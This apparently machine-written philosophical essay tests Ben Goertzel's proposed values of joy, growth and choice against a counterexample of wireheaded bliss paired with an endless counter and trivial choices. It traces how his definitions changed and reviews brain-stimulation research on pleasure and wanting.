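# Wireheaded bliss with trivial novelty: a test of joy, growth and choice as values

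## The three values and the future they were meant to exclude

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed joy, growth and choice as values to guide a future far beyond humanity. Goertzel helped to organise the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims to build machines with the breadth of human intelligence or more, and he expects such machines to replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. Moral codes that developed in human societies may not fit that future, so he looked for values general enough to apply to almost any kind of mind. In 2004 he combined the three values under the name Voluntary Joyous Growth.

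Goertzel added growth and choice as safeguards on joy, with growth meant to exclude a universe of unchanging ecstasy and choice meant to protect individuals. A possible counterexample to both safeguards is a future in which machines keep every mind in bliss by direct stimulation. A counter runs upwards forever, so each moment brings a new number, and each mind has a menu of nearly identical options. Taken literally, this future may contain the joy, growth and choice Goertzel asked for, but it looks very much like the ecstasy he wanted to exclude.

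The example draws on two familiar ideas, wireheading and the experience machine. Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain or mind rather than through the activities that normally cause it. This could be done with an electrode, as the name suggests, or with a drug or an edit to the software of an artificial mind. The experience machine, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, is a device that gives a person any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank. A person on the machine can have the experience of friends and a career, whereas a wirehead need not have the experience of doing anything.

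### From happiness to Voluntary Joyous Growth

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, asked which values should guide the universe after a Transcension, his term, taken from a Damien Broderick novel, for the point at which technology fundamentally changes the nature of life and mind. The better-known Singularity is one kind of Transcension, in which progress becomes too fast for humans to keep up, but a Transcension could also come slowly. Goertzel saw two strong options. One was an AI that follows some variant of Voluntary Joyous Growth and rewrites itself into a vast superintelligence. The other was an AI dictator that keeps the peace and stops anyone from creating dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred the first, and wanted much more research into the risks of both.

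Values for that setting must be abstract enough to apply beyond human minds and societies but still have some content, and meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. Goertzel's definitions are loose largely because they must apply so broadly.

He also did not claim to prove the values. He argued that reasoning can check how well an ethical system serves a principle, but that the choice of principle ultimately rests on something nonrational. He suggested instead that some principles are "universal attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many different complex systems. The objection that the three values lack a rational foundation would therefore not trouble him much. A counterexample is harder for him to dismiss, because he added growth and choice to deal with particular outcomes, and one can ask whether they do so.

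He started from what he called Cosmic Hedonism, which puts happiness above everything else and aims to maximise the total amount of it in the cosmos. He left open what happiness is, but understanding it could become the first part of the goal, before maximising it.

Even a perfect definition of joy would leave a problem that Goertzel informally called the "universal orgasm": the happiest possible universe might consist of a single massive wave of joy. He allowed that perhaps everyone wants this in a sense, but he worried that mind, intelligence, life and humanity might vanish in the process. He did not raise the common objections to wireheading, that the joy would be fake or come from the wrong source.

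His remedy, the Principle of Joyous Growth, was to maximise both happiness and growth. He interpreted growth very generally, as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He used "pattern" to mean a representation that is simpler than the thing it represents, such as a short rule that describes a long regular sequence. A constant ecstatic scream adds no patterns after its first moment, so the principle excludes it.

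Goertzel added a demand for pattern because he feared the loss of mind and life, but the demand does not quite address that fear. Pattern often accompanies mind and life, since minds and living things are rich in pattern and produce more of it, but it can also increase where there is little or no mind. The letter of a value is what its stated definition requires, and its point is what its author introduced it to secure. The counterexample satisfies the letter without achieving the point.

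Goertzel came close to saying so himself. He wrote that Joyous Growth rules out the universal orgasm "unless it involves a continually increasing amount of pattern in the universe". Perhaps he was thinking of an ecstatic universe that kept producing new mathematics, new music and new kinds of mind, which would contain much more than bliss. But his wording allows any kind of pattern, and doesn't require the ecstatic mind to have anything to do with it. Bliss with a counter running beside it seems to fit the exception as well as bliss with music does, provided that an endless count really does add pattern. That assumption needs more argument than it may seem to.

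He also recognised that one cannot always maximise two quantities at once. He expected that in practice one must maximise a weighted average of happiness and growth. Different weights would lead to different outcomes, and he counted all of them as falling under the principle. He specified no weights and set no minimum for growth. This matters for the universal orgasm because a weighting that heavily favours happiness could accept a universe with very little growth.

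Goertzel added choice as a third quantity to maximise because Joyous Growth alone does not protect existing minds. Humans are far from maximally happy, and he accepted that under Joyous Growth alone they are "basically begging to be transcended". The principle is even consistent with painlessly annihilating unhappy or unproductive minds and replacing them with better ones. Under the value of choice, sentient beings should be free to choose their own destiny, even if they prefer unhappiness to happiness or the stagnation that growth is supposed to prevent in the universe as a whole.

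This protection is limited because when wills conflict, Voluntary Joyous Growth sides with the being whose choice will lead to greater universal happiness and growth. If superhuman AIs worked out that joy and growth would be greatest if the matter and energy in human bodies were used for something else, human choices would still count against doing so, but only as one factor. Goertzel considered making choice the primary criterion and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts, but objected that minds might then all retire forever into private video-game worlds.

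### A stricter version inside the same essay

The essay also contains a more demanding account of the three values, which came out of an exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki on SL4, an email list for futurists. Smigrodzki had proposed an ethics with a single rule: find rules that will be accepted. Goertzel argued that this rule, when spelled out, is very close to Voluntary Joyous Growth. Acceptance presupposes minds with a will of their own. He suggested that one version of happiness is the state of such a mind when it can determine enough of its destiny by free choice. But minds often accept rules that are bad for them even by their own standards, through ignorance or self-delusion, so the community that accepts the rules should grow in knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness.

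The only real difference Goertzel saw between this account and his own principle was where the growth takes place, in the universe at large or within the minds of the community. That difference is small for most futures but very large for the counterexample, because a machine counting in empty space may add something to the universe but leaves nobody any wiser. Happiness in the sense of determining one's own destiny is also much harder to produce with an electrode than happiness as a pleasant feeling. He treated the two accounts as nearly equivalent, which suggests that he was not thinking of cases where they differ sharply.

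Goertzel seriously considered adding compassion to the three values, but decided that it follows from them, since beings who respect each other's choices and want joy and growth everywhere will have reason to be good to one another. Philip Sutton, who read an earlier version, thought the list lacked a value for preserving what already exists. Goertzel called this value Nostalgia and replied that he saw intrinsic value in growth and development but not in maintaining the past. If the universe became so full that the two conflicted, he would choose growth. The 2004 definition therefore doesn't require a new pattern to have any connection to an older one.

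### How the definitions changed

Goertzel made that connection five years later in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, which he wrote as a series of blog posts in 2009 and published as a book in 2010. He describes Cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. In the post *Joy, Growth and Choice*, he defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones. He adds that it is not enough for new patterns to keep appearing. Growth also needs some continuity, in which old patterns expand and improve and so yield new ones that go beyond them. Some old patterns may have to give way, but stasis and degeneration both count as failures.

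Joy also changes. In 2004 it meant happiness, with the definition left for later, and now it means the feeling of increasing unity, togetherness and order. Someone could try to wirehead even this by stimulating the feeling while nothing comes together. But Goertzel wants new patterns to join into wholes, and he wants minds to have the joy of coming together with their environments and each other. A mind alone in a tank lacks that joy whatever it feels, so it is hard to count the stimulated feeling as joy in his sense.

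Goertzel says in the same post that choice is the only one of the three values that requires individual minds. He concedes that a cosmos without individuals could have growth and joy, which is significant because it leaves only choice to rule out such a future. Valuing choice, for him, means valuing individuals who decide, though they need no illusion of an all-powerful free will and may understand their own decisions as part of wider processes around them.

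In *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011), another blog post, he tries to explain why these three values are the fundamental ones. He now defines growth as the change from present possibility into future actuality, as when the form implicit in a seed becomes a plant. Choice is the change from future possibility into present actuality, as when the interplay of seed and environment selects one of the many plants the seed might become. Growth without choice could be an undifferentiated flourishing of everything, which choice pares down to "interesting structures". He says little more about joy than that it "just is".

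The 2011 wording is more elegant than the earlier one and much more permissive. Every number in a count is implicit in the rule for counting and becomes actual when the machine reaches it, so counting fits the 2011 definition of growth almost perfectly. Choice no longer requires anyone who chooses, since human free will is only one manifestation of it. The post does offer one argument to a defender of the values. Goertzel considered adding Self or Reflection to the list but decided against it, because he thought that growth leads to intelligence and so to selves, and that a universe which then gave up its selves would be shrinking. If he is right, a future that dissolves its minds into one wave of joy fails on growth whatever else it produces. However, this argument relies on a claim about what growth tends to bring with it, which is not part of the definition.

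Ten years later, in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) sketches ways to quantify the three values in any complex system, relative to a chosen definition of pattern and a local direction of time. Joy is patterns persisting through time. Growth is new patterns forming. Choice is a self-referential pattern of decreasing "graphtropy", his term for the share of possible distinctions between observations that an observer can draw. Roughly, the system narrows things down in a way that refers back to itself. The paper also lists joy, growth and choice among the goals that a practical intelligent system pursues side by side, together with survival and the discovery of new things, and treats none of them as a master value.

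The 2021 version of joy doesn't mention feeling, so even a quartz crystal scores fairly high on it. Goertzel offers the formulas as rough measures for intelligent systems and presumably didn't mean them to apply to crystals. But the constant scream of 2004 also gets the highest score for joy, because it is a pattern that persists perfectly. Under the 2009 version, an unchanging state would be hard to count as joy, because nothing in it is becoming more unified.

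The 2009 wording is the strictest on joy and growth. The 2011 wording is the loosest on growth, since almost every event turns a possibility into an actuality, and the 2021 wording is the loosest on joy. On choice, the 2004 essay is the strictest and the 2011 text the loosest. The 2004 essay describes beings choosing their own destiny, which is more than picking from a menu of nearly identical pleasures, while the 2009 post requires individuals who decide but doesn't specify what they decide about. A future that passed only the loosest version of each value would mostly show that Goertzel had phrased some things carelessly. A serious counterexample has to satisfy the 2004 definition of choice and the 2009 definitions of joy and growth, or at least show why a defender of the values can't rely on them.

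### Goertzel in 2026

Goertzel's recent statements use different terms. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with Shapira about whether advanced AI will kill everyone, he expressed the view that an AGI needs an initial goal system with compassion and benefit to others among its top-level goals. In 2004 he treated compassion as a by-product of the three values. He also told Shapira that a superintelligence is unlikely to concern itself with optimising functions, which is hard to square with a principle that begins with the word "maximise". He seems as attached to growth as ever, since he thinks that permanently fixing the 2026 values of some part of human society into a very powerful system would invite bizarre failures.

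Goertzel now tends to speak of two drives that need balancing rather than quantities to maximise, an idea he takes from the work of David "Weaver" Weinbaum on open-ended intelligence. Individuation is a mind's drive to maintain its own boundaries and identity, and self-transcendence is its drive to go beyond what it has been. In a September post, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) argues that a healthy mind keeps both within a workable range. A mind dissolves if it has too little individuation, stagnates if it has too little self-transcendence, and becomes grandiose and destroys itself if it has too much self-transcendence.

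This scheme resembles the older one, with self-transcendence in the place of growth and individuation doing some of what choice did for individuals. The universal orgasm would fail on both counts, as stagnation and as dissolution. Still, Goertzel may not have replaced joy, growth and choice, since he would not need to restate them in a debate about AI risk or a polemic against a rival's call for a slowdown. The clearest change is that self-transformation now has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so more is no longer always better. These limits do little to exclude a blissful mind that changes by one trivial step at a time, unless trivial steps do not count as transformation.

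## The counterexample, premise by premise

### The future in detail

In the counterexample, machines run everything and use direct stimulation to keep every mind at the greatest pleasure it can feel. They also switch off habituation, the process by which people get used to good things, so the pleasure never fades. Nobody does anything, since nobody needs or wants to.

In this universe, a machine stores a whole number and adds one to it every second. It adds memory whenever the number outgrows the space available. Physics may not allow the count to go on forever, but the same limit would apply to any other kind of endless growth.

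Once a day, each mind picks one of a thousand bliss settings from a menu, and the machines always apply its choice. Setting 412 might be very slightly warmer than setting 411, and a mind that tried both could just about tell them apart. No setting restores ordinary life or lets the mind leave.

Nobody seems to have published this exact example, but its parts appear in the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His web page *Singularity Fun Theory* asks whether "blissing out" one's pleasure centre is the highest form of existence and, separately, whether people would have to modify themselves to enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years or else find eternal life boring. In *In Praise of Boredom* he admits to a small, unreasonable fear of a world in which the remaining differences matter no more than shades of pixels in a video game. The counterexample combines these worries and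 uses the trivial activity to supply the growth that pure bliss lacks.

### Four premises and how to resist them

The argument has four premises:

1. The future contains joy.
2. It contains growth.
3. It contains choice.
4. It is bad, or far worse than other futures within reach.

If all four premises are true, then joy, growth and choice, as stated, do not suffice for a good future. The second half of the last premise matters because a universe full of intensely happy minds may well be better than an empty one. Someone who thinks so can still call it a terrible waste if the same resources could have supported friendship and discovery. In that case, the three values would suffice for a future with something good in it, but not for one worth aiming at, which is what Goertzel wanted them for.

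A defender who denies that the future contains joy has to explain what the stimulated pleasure lacks. Goertzel's remarks on drugs don't help much. In *Joy and Pain* (2009), another post in the Cosmist series, he asks whether the pleasure of smoking crack is true joy. He answers that it is a brief rush of incredible unity in which some parts of the mind feel great joy and others are effectively asleep. The imagined machines could presumably correct both faults by making the pleasure last and involving the whole mind. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he adds that people who reach nirvana-like states through psychedelics may have experiences as profound as those of meditators, though on average harder to sustain. He doesn't seem to think that an artificial source rules out joy.

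The defender has a stronger argument when he says that stasis is not the path to joy. This counts against the claim that a mind held at its maximum feels joy, unless the machines can stimulate the feeling of increasing unity without an actual increase. One reader of *Joy and Pain* asked whether joy depends on an actual or only a perceived gain in integrity, and the post supports both readings. It calls joy a feeling, but it also says that a mind feels joy when patterns central to its function and integrity increase.

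To deny that the future contains growth, one must deny that the count adds pattern or hold that growth requires more than new pattern. AI research offers two stricter standards. The blog post *Consciousness and how it got to be that way* (2013) quotes the researcher Laurent Orseau on agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Such an agent cannot fake new knowledge for itself, because it already knows whatever it would introduce. A mind that knows how to count likewise learns nothing from the next number. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), equates interest with progress in compressing data into shorter descriptions. Familiar regularity is boring, so the count would lose its interest almost at once. Either standard gives a good reason to reject the count, but Goertzel's definitions include neither.

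The counterexample is weakest on choice, because no option on the menu offers a different destiny. A defender of the counterexample can reply that Goertzel treats choice as a quantity and that the menu provides some of it, but this reply is weak because a thousand nominal options may add up to very little choice. A better reply is to revise the example so that the minds freely chose permanent bliss before the machines began, or so that they have an exit nobody ever wants to use.

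Finally, a defender can accept the first three premises and say that the future is fine. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Complex Novelty* does this for "orgasmium", a futurist term for matter organised to experience nothing but pleasure. He says it doesn't horrify him and that he would find an eternity of proving useless theorems worse. The position is consistent but awkward for Goertzel, given why he added growth. Near the end of the 2004 essay, Goertzel jokes that he isn't much drawn to the "eternal orgasm" of Metaqualia, a poster on the SL4 list.

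### The separate, noticed and enjoyed versions

The description so far leaves open how the register relates to the minds. In the separate version, it runs apart from them and no mind knows it exists. In the noticed version, every mind perceives each new number, but the pleasure comes entirely from the stimulation. In the enjoyed version, the bliss is about the numbers. The machines have altered each mind so that the next number delights it, much as a new proof might delight a mathematician.

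The versions differ in what would happen if the register broke down. In the separate version, no mind could tell that anything had happened. In the noticed version, the display would freeze, but everyone would feel as good as before. In the enjoyed version, the delight would end, or at least lose its object.

The obvious objection to the separate version is that growth ought to take place in minds. This seems decisive when a machine counts in empty space, but weaker in the noticed version, where each mind perceives something it has never perceived before. One could object to the noticed version that the growth has nothing to do with the joy, but this doesn't apply to the enjoyed version, where the growth causes the joy. One could still object that the next number isn't worth so much delight. That may be correct, but it is a judgement about what deserves to be enjoyed, and Goertzel's three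 values include no such judgement.

The closest published example to the enjoyed version is in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Complex Novelty*. Peer, a character who lives as software, has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. He objects that Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the previous 162,328, and that a mind which changes so little is scarcely experiencing time.

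Peer's life is still much richer than the one in the counterexample. He has written more than three hundred comic operas and proved new results in group theory, and a part of his software called the exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Even the table legs could surprise him. One commenter imagines that Peer finds something crawling in the 89,402nd and has to revise his theory of table legs. A mind that only watches a count would get no such surprise from the next number.

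The enjoyed version looks less like wireheading. The machines have changed each mind to enjoy the count, so they may no longer need to cause the pleasure directly. This also weakens the objection that the joy is about nothing. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock that he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, even if it was more fun than science. Someone on the pill has discovered nothing, but a mind watching the register has seen a new number, so anyone who refuses the pill for lack of a discovery needs a different reason to refuse the register.

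### The definitions, phrase by phrase

The three versions get different results when tested against the wording of the 2004 essay and the 2009 post *Joy, Growth and Choice*. The 2004 rows include the stricter account of growth that Goertzel reached in his exchange with Smigrodzki.

| Phrase | Separate | Noticed | Enjoyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "happiness" (2004) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More "amount and complexity of patterns" (2004) | Amount perhaps, complexity doubtful | The same | The same |
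| Minds that grow in knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness (2004, stricter account) | No | A little knowledge at most | A little knowledge at most |
| Beings "choose their own destiny" (2004) | Only with a different history or an exit | The same | The same |
| New patterns "out of old ones" (2009) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old patterns "expanded" (2009) | Yes, since the numerals get longer | Yes | Yes |
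| Old patterns "improved" (2009) | No | No | No |
| "the feeling of increasing unity" (2009) | Only if stimulated | Only if stimulated | Arguably yes |
| Minds "coming together with their environments" (2009) | No | Barely | With one small part of them |
| Minds coming together with "each other" (2009) | No | No | Only if they share the delight |
| "individuals that decide" (2009) | Yes, about trifles | The same | The same |

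The enjoyed version does surprisingly well on joy. *Joy and Pain* explains that minds carry expectations, which are patterns they would like to see emerge. When such a pattern emerges, the seeking ends and the mind feels unity with its experience. A mind that longs for 1,000,001 and then sees it fits this account closely. The pattern must also be central to the mind's function, and it is, because the machines have made counting central.

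Most of the 2009 wording on growth doesn't exclude the register. Each number is its predecessor plus one, so the new comes continuously out of the old. "Go beyond" is ambiguous, since 1,000 goes beyond 999 in size. Only "improved" clearly excludes the register, because 1,000 is not a better version of 999. In *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*, the word "interesting" in "interesting structures" has the same role.

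Both words are evaluative, so applying them takes a judgement about what is good. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, observes that many value terms seem to lack algorithmically simple definitions that separate their valuable forms from the others. "Growth" looks like one of these terms. Anyone who uses "improved" to separate a symphony from a longer numeral must already know what counts as an improvement, because the rest of the definition doesn't tell them. A defender could define "improved" descriptively, for instance as "more useful for making further patterns". That might work, but the new definition would also need testing.

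### Sufficiency, ranking and guidance

The argument concludes that joy, growth and choice are not sufficient to make a future good. The serious claim it must refute is that a future with plenty of all three, continuing without end, would be good. A weaker claim, that any world with some of each is good, could be tested without an exotic example, because the present world contains all three along with a great deal of misery. The register and the maximal bliss are included to test the stronger claim, but the thin menu fits that claim worst.

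Goertzel may never have held this premise. In 2004 he called the triad a minimal set and said that these were not the only qualities he considered important, and in 2009 he thought it would be "folly to attempt a definitive enumeration" of Cosmist values. But his 2004 principle lists only happiness, growth and choice as things to maximise. Since he relied on the three to produce compassion, it is fair to ask what else they would produce.

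None of this is evidence against the values being necessary. Showing that growth isn't necessary would take a good future without growth, and the counterexample is supposed to be a bad future with it. The case for necessity rests on bad futures that lack one of the values. An Alignment Forum entry, also called *Complexity of value*, suggests that a future with all our values except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience for eternity. Adding a counter next to them would produce something close to the separate version, which has novelty by some measure and seems hardly better for it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while the kinds of being we care about die out. Growth can therefore be necessary and still be far from sufficient.

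A claim that the values rank futures correctly is harder to refute, because a counterexample has to compare two futures. Suppose the machines could provide just as much bliss in a future where minds also made real discoveries and chose between very different lives. That future would score as high on joy and presumably higher on growth and choice, so the values would correctly rank it above the register. An agent that maximised them would not choose the register if it could reach the better future. The ranking fails only if the values favour the worse future, perhaps because discovery reduces bliss or because the count scores as much growth as science does. Whether that happens depends on how the values are weighted and measured, which Goertzel left open in 2004.

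Perhaps Goertzel meant the values mainly as guidance. *Some Cosmist Principles*, a list from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, presents them as three of many basic values "worth keeping in mind". The 2010 book says that dilemmas between them have no one-size-fits-all solution. In the 2004 essay, Goertzel argued that one should judge an ethical system as a whole, by whether it tends to move in accordance with the principle, and not by any single verdict. Sensible people who wanted to promote growth wouldn't settle for building a register, so the counterexample does little to weaken the values as advice for them.

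But the advice is for a future in which sensible people may not be in charge. Goertzel thought that joy, growth and choice would start out grounded in human concepts and later gain "other, related groundings". He expected abstract principles to survive the Transcension better than specific rules or the "messy" network of human moral feeling. The common sense that makes the register absurd is part of what he expected to survive less well.

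He also described how to build the values into Novamente, the AI system he was then designing. Novamente would reward its concept-creating processes for concepts with a great deal of new pattern compared with existing ones, and for concepts that tend to produce good feelings when the system thinks about them. He wanted to teach the system specific ethics as well, since he didn't think a young mind could learn from abstract principles alone. Still, a reward for new pattern is a formula, and whether it rewards the next number depends on how someone has defined pattern.

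## Joy: brain stimulation and the experience machine

The counterexample assumes that minds in permanent stimulated bliss have joy. One might doubt this, because stimulation may produce only a craving for more, without pleasure, or may produce pleasure that doesn't amount to joy. Experiments on rats and people can partly settle whether stimulation produces pleasure. Whether that pleasure amounts to joy depends on what joy is, and Goertzel's account of joy is unusual.

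### Rats that worked for a current

Wireheading has a laboratory precedent from the early 1950s. The psychologist James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

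Olds and his colleague Peter Milner, at McGill University, then let rats deliver the current to themselves. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), they reported that rats would press a lever repeatedly for a brief pulse to the septal area, a region near the midline of the brain. The rats got nothing else for pressing, yet the pulses reinforced the behaviour about as well as natural rewards do. Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself, according to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a post on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West.

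*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the later experiments in more detail. A rat in a small box could step on a pedal to receive a shock of at most half a second, and had to release the pedal and press again for another. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay where they stood to look out of the box, and then about five times an hour or less. With a rewarding electrode, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and at the most effective sites the rate reached 7,000 an hour. In one experiment with 76 electrodes spread across the midbrain and forebrain, rats sought stimulation at 36 sites and avoided it at 11.

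Some of these rats seemed never to have enough, depending on where the electrode was. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went on at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times in an hour when it had one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in a whole day when it had unlimited access. So stimulation at some sites produced an appetite that barely faded, even without anyone switching off habituation.

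An animal that presses a pedal for 26 hours may be unable to stop. Olds worried about this, so he tested whether rats would seek the current outside the box. In one test, hungry rats ran through a maze to reach the pedal. On the first run of each day, a rat had received no stimulation since the day before, so recent stimulation could not be driving it. The average time for that run still fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at the other. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

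The rats' behavior was very unlikely to be a mere reflex, since they remembered the stimulation and would put up with hardship to get more. But this doesn't show that they enjoyed it. A smoker can remember where he left his cigarettes and walk through the rain to fetch them, yet get little pleasure from smoking.

### Heath's patients

People can describe what stimulation feels like. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients institutionalized with depression, schizophrenia and other conditions, and gave some of them a button to control the current. The best known, called B-19 in the literature, was a 24-year-old man with temporal lobe epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly with chronic suicidal depression.

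Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, reported that septal stimulation gave a gay man pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. They based this on what he told them and how he behaved. They used these states to try to make him heterosexual, which is the main reason the experiment is notorious today.

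B-19 once stimulated himself some 1,500 times in a three-hour session, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. That is about once every seven seconds. Heath wrote that B-19 felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)" and protested vigorously when the session ended.

This is better evidence of pleasure than any from rats, but it is still weak. B-19 was one severely ill man, treated by a psychiatrist who hoped to produce pleasure. Both 1972 papers describing the experiment, discussed in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, came from Heath himself. Alertness and goodwill sound pleasant, but they are far from the greatest pleasure a mind can feel.

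Doctors now stimulate the human brain for other reasons, such as to prepare for surgery for drug-resistant epilepsy. They may place electrodes deep in the brain and pass small currents through them. *The origin of pleasant sensations*, by Villard, Dary and colleagues, reviewed 10,106 such stimulations in 329 patients. Only 13, in nine patients, produced pleasant sensations, while 111 produced unpleasant emotions. The pleasant sensations came mainly from stimulating the amygdala and the dorsal anterior insula, a part of the cortex folded deep inside the brain.

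Those numbers may understate how easily a current can produce pleasure, because the doctors were investigating seizures and had no reason to search for pleasure. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, a case report on a patient with epilepsy, notes that clinical studies of the disease do not usually sample the basal forebrain, the region that interested Heath. The report adds that Heath described varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients in 1964 but never produced an orgasm. Goertzel's universal orgasm therefore goes well beyond what Heath achieved in any one person.

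### Wanting without liking

Later work on rats gives the strongest reason to doubt the early interpretation. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish liking, the pleasurable reaction to a reward, from wanting, the motivation to get it. The brain produces the two by partly separate mechanisms, though they are easy to confuse because they usually occur together.

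Researchers study liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats, apes and newborn babies all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used these reactions to test electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site of self-stimulation. The current made rats eat at least four times as much as normal. If it had made food taste better, the rats should also have licked their lips more, but they did not. Some gaped at pure sugar as though it were bitter.

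Dopamine, a chemical messenger that many such electrodes release, shows the same split. Rats that have lost about 99 per cent of it in the relevant pathways still react to sweetness as before. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who also have far too little dopamine, give sweet tastes normal ratings. Raising dopamine makes animals work harder for a reward but does not make them like it more. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most so-called pleasure electrodes produced wanting but little or no pleasure. They point out that Olds, in his last publication in 1977, considered it an open question whether the rewarding sites had anything like pleasure in common.

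The facial reactions don't rule out that an electrode could produce a pleasure of its own without making sugar taste any better. Berridge and Kringelbach turned to the human patients partly for that reason. Patients such as B-19 did report pleasure, but the two researchers suggest that intense wanting can be mistaken for pleasure, because it makes people and activities seem more attractive and so makes experience seem euphoric.

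Someone could be wrong about whether he is enjoying himself, because a report of pleasure is a judgement about a whole experience, in which excitement and relief may be hard to separate from enjoyment. B-19 was also comparing his state with a suicidal depression. His testimony still makes it somewhat likely that he felt real pleasure. His 1,500 presses add very little evidence, because strong wanting would explain them just as well.

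### What a perfected technique would do

None of this weakens the counterexample much, because it assumes that the machines can produce pleasure directly. Evidence that Heath's electrodes mostly caused craving would count against that assumption only if it suggested that nothing could do so, and the research on liking suggests that something can.

Berridge and Kringelbach describe "hedonic hotspots", small sites where the right drug increases liking. In one hotspot of about a cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens, opioid drugs at least double the animal's pleased reactions to sugar. The same drugs halve those reactions when applied further back in the nucleus accumbens, and dopamine in the hotspot has no effect on them. Increasing liking requires both the right place and the right chemistry, so an electrode that excites every cell within half a millimetre of its tip, as Olds's apparently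 did, is a crude way to do it.

Some evidence suggests that human pleasure works similarly. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in looking at erotic pictures more than in looking at symbols of money. It also reduced activity in several brain regions when the reward arrived, but not while they anticipated it. The experiment reduced pleasure, which is easier than creating it, but the results support the view that enjoying a reward and looking forward to it depend on different processes.

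The hotspots amplify a rat's pleasure in something it is already tasting. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, a summary of this research, compares pleasure to a gloss or varnish that the brain paints on a sensation. If that is right, a perfected machine might need a sensation to add pleasure to. A warm glow would be enough in the separate and noticed versions of the counterexample, and in the enjoyed version the machine could add pleasure to the experience of the numbers.

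The doubt about compulsion also disappears, because the imagined minds have no lever to press. The machines supply the pleasure whether or not anyone seeks it, so there is no need to infer it from behaviour that craving could explain equally well. The mind would have to feel the pleasure consciously, since Berridge and Kringelbach think that liking reactions can sometimes occur without any feeling. A commenter on the blog post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* argues that wireheading people properly would require stimulating wanting as well as liking, and perhaps learning too. Otherwise the mind might enjoy everything but feel vaguely unsatisfied.

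Another commenter on that post objects that pleasure without variety could never be maximal. This would be a serious problem for an electrode with one setting, but the machines in the counterexample switch off habituation, so they don't need variety to prevent boredom. They can also supply contrast if some pleasures need it. A rough version of this adjustable bliss already exists. Nautilus describes a patient with a deep brain stimulator who wanted a happier setting than his doctors would allow. He eventually gave in and went home in his "median state".

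If the brain produces pleasure by physical processes, something could trigger those processes directly. The minds of the far future may be software, and if software can't feel anything, that is an objection to every future full of artificial minds, including the ones Goertzel hopes for, whether or not their pleasure comes from direct stimulation.

### Pleasure, enjoyment and increasing unity

Even if the minds feel as good as any mind can, whether they have joy depends on what joy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) uses "pleasure" to cover all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment, but philosophers disagree about what these have in common.

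The simplest answer is that pleasure is a feeling, a quality of experience much like warmth. Stimulation could then produce it in all three versions of the counterexample. The main difficulty is that the pleasure of a hot bath does not feel much like the pleasure of finishing a proof. Nozick suggests a way round this in a later passage that accompanies *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He counts as a pleasure any feeling that someone wants at least partly for its own felt qualities, whatever those are.

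Under this 1989 definition, the machines could produce pleasure in two ways. They could change how a mind feels, or they could leave the feeling alone and make the mind want it for its own sake. Even a dull sensation would then count as a pleasure if the mind desired it for what it was like. Nozick accepts a similar consequence for masochists, whose pain is pleasurable on his account, and admits that it is awkward. A defender of Goertzel might reasonably refuse to call the dull sensation joy, but the counterexample can instead have the machines change how the mind feels.

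In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman argues that the basic kind of pleasure is the attitude of enjoying something or being pleased about it. On his view, a sensory pleasure is a feeling that a person is pleased to be having. He imagines a man called Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet, gets it, and enjoys his life with almost no pleasant sensations.

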